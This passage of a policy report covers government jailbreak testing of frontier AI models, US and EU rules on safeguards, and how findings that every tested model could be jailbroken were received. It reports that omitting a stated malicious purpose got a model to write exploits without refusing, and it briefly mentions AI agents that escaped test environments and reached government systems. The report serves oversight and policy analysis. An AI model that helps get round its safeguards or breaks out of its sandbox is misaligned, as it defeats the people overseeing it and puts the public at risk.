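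The cyber test had 30 requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the one that worked best on each model. Even then, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. This evidence suggests that a Chinese open-weight model could resist common jailbreaks fairly well, less than a year after DeepSeek's had answered nearly everything.

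CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten agentic tasks that required it to develop an exploit for a software flaw. The tasks included no stated malicious purpose, and the model never refused. The two results would be consistent if its training had taught it to recognise malicious wording rather than dangerous work. An attacker who left out his motive would then need no jailbreak. The headline compliance rate for DeepSeek could not reveal this weakness because it was based only on openly malicious requests.

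A year after its change of name, CAISI was testing biological safeguards. In its test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy.

On 23 July 2026, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. According to Just Security, this was the British institute's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model, 17 months after Kyle had told it to test models from anywhere. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a week earlier and planned to publish the weights by 27 July.

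Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so these figures compare capability, not resistance to misuse. The network had no active defenders. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once it had been given initial access.

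The former State Department official wants to use such tests to decide which models American firms may host. The proposal in Just Security would make susceptibility to jailbreaks one of several measures in a common standard for American and foreign models, and the results could justify restrictions on Chinese ones. The official believes no Chinese model would come close to passing. An American open-weight model might not pass either.

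### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, also concerned cyber capability. It created the category of "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models belong to it, after consulting other officials, based on a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". The order itself set no threshold, but gave agencies 60 days to work one out.

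Developers may ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they may give officials access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early to strengthen their defences. All of this is voluntary, and by its own terms the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

Matthew Ferren and Nguyen, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, explain the order's reasoning in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*. Ferren describes the order as an attempt to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers get comparable tools. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump withdrew it in May over worries that the delay would hurt American companies competing with China. Ferren doubts that defenders will have long, since other developers may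 soon match the capabilities and many organisations are slow to install repairs even when they have them.

Safeguards play a much smaller part in this approach than they did in 2023. Under Biden's order, a model's safeguards did not affect how it was classified, but companies had to report them. Trump's order does not mention a model's safeguards.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
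| Dangers named in defining the category | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Effect of safeguards on whether a model is covered | None | Not specified |
| Information about safeguards | Companies had to report mitigations | No duty to report |
| Government access before release | Not required | Voluntary, up to 30 days |
| Approval needed for release | No | No |

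Suppose a new model can break into well-defended networks but has classifiers that block almost every request to do so. The 2023 definition plainly covered such a model, but whether the 2026 order does depends on whether the NSA tests it with the classifiers on. CAISI turns such protections off when it measures capability, and the NSA may well do the same, but the order does not require it. Vinh Nguyen, the other fellow, argues that evaluators should look at the whole system, because a model that seems unremarkable on its own may become a potent cyber tool once connected to others. By the same logic, they would also need to examine the filters.

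A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the 2026 category. CAISI can still test such a model by agreement with its developer, as it did before. The Congressional Research Service says coverage would also have gaps if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or 30 days proved too short.

The order's one measure against misuse targets users. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter criminals within reach of American courts, but probably not hackers working for foreign governments.

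Officials still cared about jailbreaks, however. Ten days after Trump signed the order, they responded to a jailbreak by imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider how such compulsory measures affect companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary framework. Officials who get 30 days with an unreleased model could find a jailbreak in that time, which may make developers less willing to give them access.

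## What does the EU Code of Practice demand of safeguards?

The United States ended its reporting duty for AI developers in January 2025. In August of that year the European Union began to apply a duty of its own. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models with "systemic risk" on the EU market, which the Act calls providers. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as serious harm to public health or security. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the article, under which a provider must

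- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing";
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Jailbreaks fall under the first two duties in Article 55, because the cybersecurity duty mainly covers intrusion and theft. The article does not mention jailbreaks or set a standard for safeguards.

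The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. If the leaked estimate of GPT-4's training compute is right, the model was above the European threshold but well below the American one.

Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice, meeting a European harmonised standard once one exists, or satisfying the Commission that their own means of compliance are adequate. Only the harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance.

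The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Independent experts drafted it, including Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*).

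### Four risks that every signatory assesses

A company that signs the chapter has to look for systemic risks of any kind, and it must always consider four in particular. The appendices, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, list these as CBRN attacks or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For CBRN and cyber risks, the test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the damage they could do.

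This list is broader than the American and British ones. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which the White House commitments and the Bletchley papers covered only in part, and manipulation has the same status in it as weapons. An earlier draft had a fifth compulsory risk, large-scale illegal discrimination. The final text mentions discrimination only as an example of a risk that companies should consider. The EU therefore narrowed its priorities in 2025, somewhat as Britain and the United States did.

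### "Sufficiently robust"

Signatories promise in Measure 5.1 to use appropriate safety mitigations, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the model is released and distributed. The Code lists examples of suitable mitigations, none of them compulsory, including filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse requests, and limiting access to vetted users.

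The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently" robust, and what that means depends on other parts of the Code. Safeguards are meant to keep systemic risk acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in its Safety and Security Framework, which it must send to the AI Office. A safeguard is therefore robust enough if the remaining risk meets the company's criteria and the company can justify those criteria.

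The Code's wording on release strategy matters most for open-weight models. Refusal training would be hard to call robust for such a model, while filtering the training data would more plausibly qualify.

Protection against theft is a separate commitment. Under it, a company need not guard a model's weights if a more capable model is already free to download, since stealing them would add little risk. Measure 5.1 has no such exemption, although jailbreaking a weak model may add just as little.

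### Who tests the safeguards, and how

Signatories have to test whether their safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning. The more a company relies on a safeguard to make a risk acceptable, the more thorough the tests must be. A company whose model has no dangerous biological knowledge can test its biology filters lightly, but one that depends on those filters has to try hard to break them. Signatories must also consider whether people have already got past their safeguards and how the safeguards' effectiveness might change.

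The chapter says that evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and that their methods should bring out its abilities at least as well as a real attacker could. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The British and American institutes had complained that they had too little time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.

A company must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one, or it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no one qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Some companies may well need this exception, because few organisations can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but it also gives companies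 a reason not to search hard.

Outside testing continues after release. Signatories give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable model and to its least protected version. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules. They also promise not to delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the risk. A working universal jailbreak for biological misuse would probably justify a longer delay, so evaluators with the most alarming results may have to wait longest to publish.

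### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

A company can avoid some of this work by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

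1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. Its scores on light benchmarks, for both general and dangerous capabilities, are no higher than those of the reference model, apart from negligible differences.
3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies for a given risk needs no outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office and the public summary of its report.

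The benchmarks in the second condition measure capability, so a model with much weaker safeguards could pass them. The third condition should exclude such a model, but only if the company knows its safeguards are weaker, and without outside evaluators the company must rely on its own tests. A bigger problem is that models released before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment, and in that period UK AISI was still breaking every system it tested. However, a new model that is no more capable than an old one adds little risk while the old one is still on the market. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because a jailbreak shows that its risks were not acceptable, the company has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment.

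### A model whose safeguards last seven hours

Suppose a company tests a version of its new model that never refuses, and finds that it helps novices plan dangerous work with a pathogen. The company adds refusal training and classifiers, then invites outside experts to attack these safeguards. The experts find a universal jailbreak after seven hours, about as long as UK AISI took to break the better-defended system in its 2025 comparison.

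The company first places the model in one of the risk tiers in its Framework. The tiers must be measurable and are defined by capability, though a company may add other measures. If the company defines its tiers by capability alone, a jailbreak does not change the model's tier, and much the same would have been true under Biden's order.

Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, taking its safeguards into account. It must include a safety margin for errors in its tests and for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The Code does not specify the size of the margin. It sets no minimum number of hours or maximum compliance rate, and a company need not measure its safeguards in hours.

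Two companies with the same test result could therefore reach opposite decisions. In this invented example, both halve the measured time as a safety margin, because an attacker might be luckier than the testers or learn from jailbreaks published after the test.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Time the experts needed | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Time after the safety margin | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
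| Minimum in the company's own Framework | 3 hours | 40 hours |
| Is the risk acceptable? | Yes | No |
| Decision | Release | Hold back, strengthen the safeguards and reassess |

Company B cannot go ahead until it reduces the risk. It might limit the riskiest biology help to vetted researchers, or withhold the whole model, and it must repeat the risk assessment after changing its safeguards. Company A can release at once, but it must defend its three-hour minimum to the AI Office. That would be difficult if its only argument were that the model could meet the minimum. A better argument might be that the jailbreak set off so many warnings that the company would have banned an ordinary user within minutes.

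### What the AI Office would learn

Company A makes this defence in a Safety and Security Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. The full report contains

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin;
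- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out;
- a description of every safety mitigation, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations;
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
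- the access and resources that the testers had.

The seven-hour jailbreak is clearly a relevant result, so the company could not leave it out. The comparison also shows officials what the model can do and how much of that its safeguards block, which a report under Biden's order might not have shown.

The public would learn much less. Companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets. A published summary might describe Company A's safeguards in general terms without mentioning the seven hours.

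Suppose somebody posts the jailbreak online two months after release. If Company A's justification relied on how many hours an attacker would need, it no longer holds. The company must update its report within "a reasonable amount of time" and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must restrict or withdraw the model, or repair the safeguards.

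The short deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on harm, so the posted jailbreak alone would not start them. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must later send an analysis of the causes, including how anyone got around the safeguards. An attack that almost succeeded counts as a near miss, which can oblige the company to update its Model Report.

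### How the drafts changed

The text went through three public drafts. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced the first in November 2024. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained far more numbers than the final Code. It proposed dozens of "key performance indicators", such as having 80% of the evaluations for the highest risk tier meet the state of the art and having half of them reproduced. Large companies would have spent 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work.

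These targets measured how much work a company did. No version of the Code set a pass mark for safeguards. Even in this version, which had more numerical targets than any other, the commitment on safety mitigations had none, and it didn't mention jailbreaks. It called only for state-of-the-art measures in proportion to the risk.

| | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks in the commitment on safety mitigations | Not mentioned | Named as a pressure that safeguards must withstand |
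| Examples of safeguards | Six, all optional | Eight, all optional |
| Risk tiers | On a fixed scale comparable between companies, where possible | Defined by each company |
| Percentage targets | Many, but none for the strength of safeguards | None |

The third draft, of 11 March 2025, removed the indicators and gave companies more freedom in how they achieved the Code's aims, according to LexisNexis (2025). The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its changes as mainly clarifying and simplifying. But the final wording on jailbreaks is stricter than the second draft's, under which a company could have pointed to widely used methods that every tester knew how to beat. The final Code requires a company to show that its safeguards are robust enough for its own model.

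The loss of the comparable scale is more regrettable. With shared tiers, the AI Office could easily have seen when one company tolerated a risk that its rivals did not. It now has to work this out from Frameworks that may define their tiers quite differently.

### Who signed

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the copyright provisions.

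Although Meta refused to sign the Code, Article 55 still requires it to show that its own methods are adequate if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. This might suit a company that releases open-weight models and doubts it can meet Measure 5.1, but the Commission will probably have the Code in mind when it judges those methods. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence expectations elsewhere.

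### Too vague or too heavy

Commenters on the drafts asked for more detail about which safeguards the Code required. The experts replied in the second draft that the field had few solutions known to work. They preferred to judge results, because a fixed list of measures might go out of date or even become "actively counterproductive".

This is a good reason not to prescribe a particular type of filter, but a weaker reason to leave out any measure of the result. An outcome-based rule could require, for instance, that a team with stated skills and access fail to find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. The figure would need frequent revision, and testers would need the same access at every company. Those are reasons to put the figure in guidance that officials can change quickly, but the Code does not ask for one there either.

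Others thought the drafts had become too weak. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, warned that the third draft would "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Its concerns were mainly about transparency and fundamental rights, not jailbreaks.

Other critics also complained early on that the Code was too burdensome. *EU AI Act unpacked #19*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, observed that the first draft introduced obligations that were not in the Act. Some respondents objected to a rule that a company's report to the AI Office should match the one it used for its own decisions. They feared that legal departments would start requiring approval before staff could study systemic risks. The experts accepted this objection and removed the rule. They also let small companies send less detailed reports and any company reuse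 earlier assessments that were still appropriate.

Kaplan's complaint has some basis, because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or public summaries. It is less convincing about jailbreaks. The Act itself requires adversarial testing and risk mitigation, and a company could hardly do either properly while ignoring the most common way around its safeguards.

The chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups also worried about the burden. In a statement published with the chapter, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, including many far behind the best. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, find measures other than computing power, or make it easy for a company to contest the presumption that its model carries systemic risk.

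They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and recommended copying how UK AISI recruits technical experts. This is more urgent because the Code sets no pass mark. Checking a reported compliance rate against a legal maximum takes no special skill, but judging whether seven hours is long enough requires knowing how people attack models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not penalise anybody under these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). The 3% figure applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover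 of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A request for information is the mildest of these powers and the natural first step. Signatories have already agreed to keep much of what officials would want, including detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The AI Office can also ask for more samples from a test. In the case above, it could read more of Company A's jailbroken answers and judge for itself how much they would help somebody with a pathogen.

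Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs gave as examples of models with systemic risk. By then most customers will probably have moved to newer models.

The Commission has also issued guidelines on how it interprets the Act's rules for these models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the Commission fined Company A over its seven-hour safeguards and the company appealed, judges would have to decide whether it had done enough to mitigate the risk.

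## How was the finding that every model could be jailbroken received?

The EU's Code leaves companies and officials to argue over how hard a safeguard should be to break. That argument had been public since 20 May 2024, when UK AISI announced on the eve of the Seoul summit that the models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. The British and American institutes reported something similar about a named model in November 2024. In December 2025 the British institute extended the finding to every system it had tested, though by then the British government was presenting the finding as progress.

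| | Wording of the finding | What officials wrote alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "All tested LLMs remain highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks" | Some models gave harmful answers without a jailbreak |
| November 2024 | The safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers | The findings were preliminary and matched research on other companies' models |
| December 2025 | "every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass" | "huge strides are being made" |

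### May 2024: "highly vulnerable"

The UK government's May 2024 press release, which the website SystemTek reposted as *UK Government’s trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors* (2024), was mainly about the institute's new office in San Francisco rather than jailbreaks. The Independent's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office* and Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* also put the office first and the test results second. Even UK AISI's own technical post listed jailbreaks last among its four main findings.

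Other journalists led with the finding. The Guardian's headline was *AI chatbots’ safeguards can be easily bypassed, say UK researchers*. In the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood, Villegas (2024) attributed the finding to the government as a whole, under the headline *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds*.

TechRadar's *AI guardrails can be easily beaten, even if you don't mean to* overstated the evidence. The institute had written that some models gave harmful outputs "even without dedicated attempts to circumvent their safeguards". Its testers had asked openly harmful questions without using a jailbreak, so nobody had beaten a guardrail by accident. Engadget made a similar mistake when it wrote that models had produced harmful outputs without researchers trying to elicit them. The correct reading is arguably worse for security, because it means that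 some people with bad intentions could get harmful outputs just by asking for them.

Infosecurity Magazine also led with the jailbreaks, but it then described the capability tests and concluded that the models were probably not much help to cyber-attackers. Most of the other coverage did not explain what a jailbroken model could help someone do.

In UK AISI's progress report, published the same day, the institute's chair wrote that the safeguards were vulnerable to "even basic" jailbreaks, but he also warned that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation". The government evidently did not see the finding as a reason to legislate at once.

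### November 2024: a call for a recall

The joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew a narrower response. The most pointed reaction came from the Center for AI Policy, an American group campaigning for binding rules on AI. It wrote that in any other industry, a key product that failed important safety tests would be recalled and future versions significantly delayed. It also asked what risks came from companies that invested less in safety than Anthropic, and it wanted Congress to authorise US AISI formally.

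The comparison with a recall is partly fair, because Anthropic did not have to meet any public standard for the model's safeguards before releasing it. But this also meant there was no test the model could have failed, and the institutes had warned against treating their findings as a judgment on its release. A recall would also have sent customers back to the previous Sonnet, which had shown no clear sign of being better protected.

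The Center for AI Policy called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination". It is right to worry about that, but the institutes had tested capabilities and safety mechanisms separately. Nobody had published a test of whether a jailbroken Claude would give expert biology help to someone who wanted a weapon.

### December 2025: "huge strides"

On 18 December 2025 the British government announced the institute's first trends report in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The announcement still included the finding that every model could be jailbroken, but only in a subordinate clause. The main clause was about the "huge strides" being made, and the words "highly" and "basic" no longer appeared.

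Some of this change was justified, because the best-protected system had taken the institute's experts hours to break and had required a new attack. However, the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system, which "some form of bypass" understates.

The figure for progress also became vaguer and more impressive as others repeated it. The UK AI Security Institute had compared two unnamed systems on requests about biological misuse, and had warned that progress could look very muted elsewhere. The UK government wrote of a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations" and did not mention biology. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* described the increase as occurring "across multiple model generations". A reader of that article could reasonably have concluded that AI safeguards in general had been getting steadily stronger for years.

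Other headlines presented the same report differently. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) included both of the government's points, that safeguards were improving and that they remained vulnerable. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* described the models' capabilities as improving and mentioned only the weakness of the safeguards.

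BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, gave the bleakest account in *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. The claim in that title is hard to support or refute because capabilities and safeguards have no common unit. One could even argue the reverse from the government's figures, since the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between systems released six months apart, while the length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete was doubling every eight months. That comparison doesn't mean very much either, for the same reason.

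Ministers chose to lead with the optimistic reading, which had a basis in the institute's own reference to "improving safeguards". AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in the press release that evidence would help to "unlock" AI's benefits for growth and public services. The government wanted businesses and hospitals to adopt AI, so it had an obvious reason to prefer the phrase "huge strides" to "highly vulnerable".

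### What developers said

The institute did not name any companies in its May 2024 results, so none had to respond. Villegas instead collected earlier statements from developers. OpenAI said it did not permit people to use its technology to generate hateful, harassing or violent content, Meta said it had tested Llama 2 to find and reduce problematic responses, and Google said it had built safety filters into Gemini. These statements do not contradict the institute's results, because a company can forbid harmful use, test its model and install filters, and still have a model that is vulnerable to a basic jailbreak.

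In later statements, Anthropic and OpenAI described jailbreaks as faults that government testers had helped them fix. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, gave a similar account in a New York Times profile, which The Indian Express republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. He said that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back, and that "they actually strengthen their system with us".

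*Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reported that the institute had found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI had fixed them all before release. This account can make the problem sound closer to solved than it is. Fixing every known vulnerability does not rule out another jailbreak, and the institute was still finding one in each system it tested that year. A jailbreak alone would also not have been enough to develop a weapon.

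According to the business magazine Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly objected that the British and American institutes did not use standardised tests. The complaint is plausible, since the two institutes had scored Claude's answers differently. But the article quotes neither company and contains mistakes, such as dating the British institute to 2024, so it is weak evidence of what the companies thought.

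Anthropic had a much more serious dispute with the American government in June 2026, over the narrow jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, cites disagreement over this "perceived security flaw" as one justification for the directive restricting the model. The restrictions covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company suspended access for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying. Two years earlier, jailbreaks that worked on almost every harmful question had not led to restrictions on any of the models. The difference was probably due more to Fable 5's capabilities than to how badly its safeguards had failed.

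### Why specialists were not surprised

Security researchers had expected results like those of May 2024. Ten months earlier, researchers in The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023) said there was no known way to prevent all attacks of the kind they had found. Specialists had tried for nearly a decade to stop similar attacks on image-recognition systems, without success. UK AISI acknowledged in its post that researchers had often overcome such safeguards with relatively simple attacks. Engadget also treated the finding as unsurprising, asking sarcastically, "who saw that coming, right?"

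Earlier demonstrations mostly showed that a jailbroken model would answer. The government's tests were more useful to security officials because they covered capabilities of particular concern and checked for signs that a jailbreak made a model less accurate.

Writers for corporate security staff were more concerned with the risk to companies that use AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported the results alongside a survey by the software company Splunk, in which 93% of security leaders said their companies had deployed generative AI, and more than a third of those companies had put no safeguards of their own around it. In another survey, by the security company Trellix, more than nine in ten of over 500 security executives thought that using the technology without clear regulation put their organisations at risk. Neither survey covered the institute's tests, but both help to explain why a finding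 about chatbots and dangerous knowledge interested people whose job is to protect company data. Raconteur advised regulated firms to test AI systems themselves instead of trusting the supplier.

The May 2024 results omitted the models' names, which made the finding hard for these buyers to use. A bank that read the results could not tell whether it was paying for one of the vulnerable models. Most news reports mentioned the omission but gave it little attention.

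Testers have reasons to withhold models' names. A company may be less willing to hand over a model if the tester will publicly embarrass it, and a published ranking would direct attackers to the weakest product. The New York Times, for safety reasons, did not name a model it had watched the red team break. These arguments are weaker once the developer has fixed the weakness, and the November 2024 report shows that the institutes could publish safeguard results for a named model when its developer cooperated.

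### "Testing without teeth"

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, made the most developed criticism of the testing. It published *Safety first?* (2024) on 17 May, three days before the first results, so it was criticising the arrangement rather than these particular tests. It cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the access it had requested to their latest models before release. On 20 May, UK AISI's chair wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-release testing, but mentioned only one frontier model that his staff had tested before release. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a company can engage for months without giving any access.

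Testers also had limited access to the models. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, they usually just sent prompts through the same kind of interface that software developers use, and could not examine the training data. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company could change a model's safety features after the test and release a different version from the one testers had evaluated.

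The Ada Lovelace Institute's main objection was that UK AISI could not block a release or make a company add safeguards first. It compared this to testing drugs against standards set solely by a drug company, with no regulator able to refuse approval. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, said in a profile reprinted by The Indian Express that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Under the arrangement his government set up, however, companies could still choose whether to submit their models for testing.

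In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a fuller study, *Under the radar?* (2024), based on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. The institute concluded that evaluations alone cannot determine whether a model is safe in real-world conditions. Developers can train a model on the questions that testers will ask, or choose the tests that suit them. Some interviewees said that poor results did not always change a company's decision to release a model.

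The Ada Lovelace Institute's two publications are in some tension. In May it said testing was meaningful only when backed by approval powers. In July it ranked licensing as the least viable current use of evaluations, behind exploring risks and investigating particular companies. If tests cannot establish that a model is safe, even when they find no jailbreak, a regulator will struggle to justify approving it. Refusal would be easier to justify, because one successful jailbreak proves a weakness. But every model had such a weakness, so refusing approval after any jailbreak would have kept all of them off the market.

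UK AISI does not seem to have answered the Ada Lovelace Institute by name. The closest it came to a reply is its account of its early lessons, which concedes much of the criticism. Its staff thought the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe. They wanted to test models again after significant updates, which would reduce the risk of a bait-and-switch, but they described this as more sophisticated than their existing approach. They defended the tests as a way to check companies' claims, inform governments and help developers strengthen safeguards. They did not discuss whether UK AISI should be able to block a release, which was a decision for ministers and Parliament.

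Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also made the point about access, but for outside researchers in general, who have less leverage than a government. It examined six developers and called them "gatekeepers", able to favour research that suited their priorities or threatened their business less.

MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute now credited Britain's AI Security Institute with "world-class technical capacity" but still wanted a regulator that could compel access to models.

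In September 2026 the White House interrupted the British institute's access by asking the leading companies to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Access resumed after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute highly effective, but concluded that it could no longer take such access for granted. In 2024, the critics had mostly worried that companies would refuse access. A British law compelling access would deal with that, but might leave an American company with contradictory instructions from two governments.

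### Ministers and Parliament

Narayan had defended the voluntary arrangement a few weeks before the interruption. In August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, he told Reuters that the government would look at compulsory testing if circumstances changed. He said its priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". He also called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* noted that Britain had announced no mandatory testing.

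A cross-party committee of MPs was less satisfied. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but noted that it "is not a regulator". The MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, independently verify companies' safety claims and halt deployment.

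The MPs also observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". For example, if the institute jailbreaks a model in seven hours and the developer considers that long enough, nobody in Britain has the authority to overrule the developer. In its summary, the committee cited both bypassed safeguards and agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The incidents involving agents seem to have influenced legislators more than two years of jailbreak results had.

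### Were the safeguards useless?

Many readers of the May 2024 coverage probably came away thinking that every model could be jailbroken. Cybersecurity Dive called the safeguards "ineffective", and Engadget concluded that they were "insufficient". Engadget's claim is weaker, because an ineffective safeguard stops nobody, while an insufficient one may stop many people but not enough of them, or not the most dangerous.

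The institute's results contradict the first claim. Without an attack, most models refused most harmful questions, and even the most compliant one answered only 28% of the private set. To see what that is worth, suppose 1,000 people each put one harmful question to that model. Of these, 900 ask plainly and give up if the model refuses, while 100 use a working jailbreak and keep trying until they succeed. The safeguards stop

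900 × (1 − 0.28) = 648 people,

or about 65% of the total. If all 1,000 are would-be fraudsters, a good deal of fraud may never happen. If they want help with a pathogen, the 100 who persist are the ones a government fears most, and the safeguards have stopped none of them.

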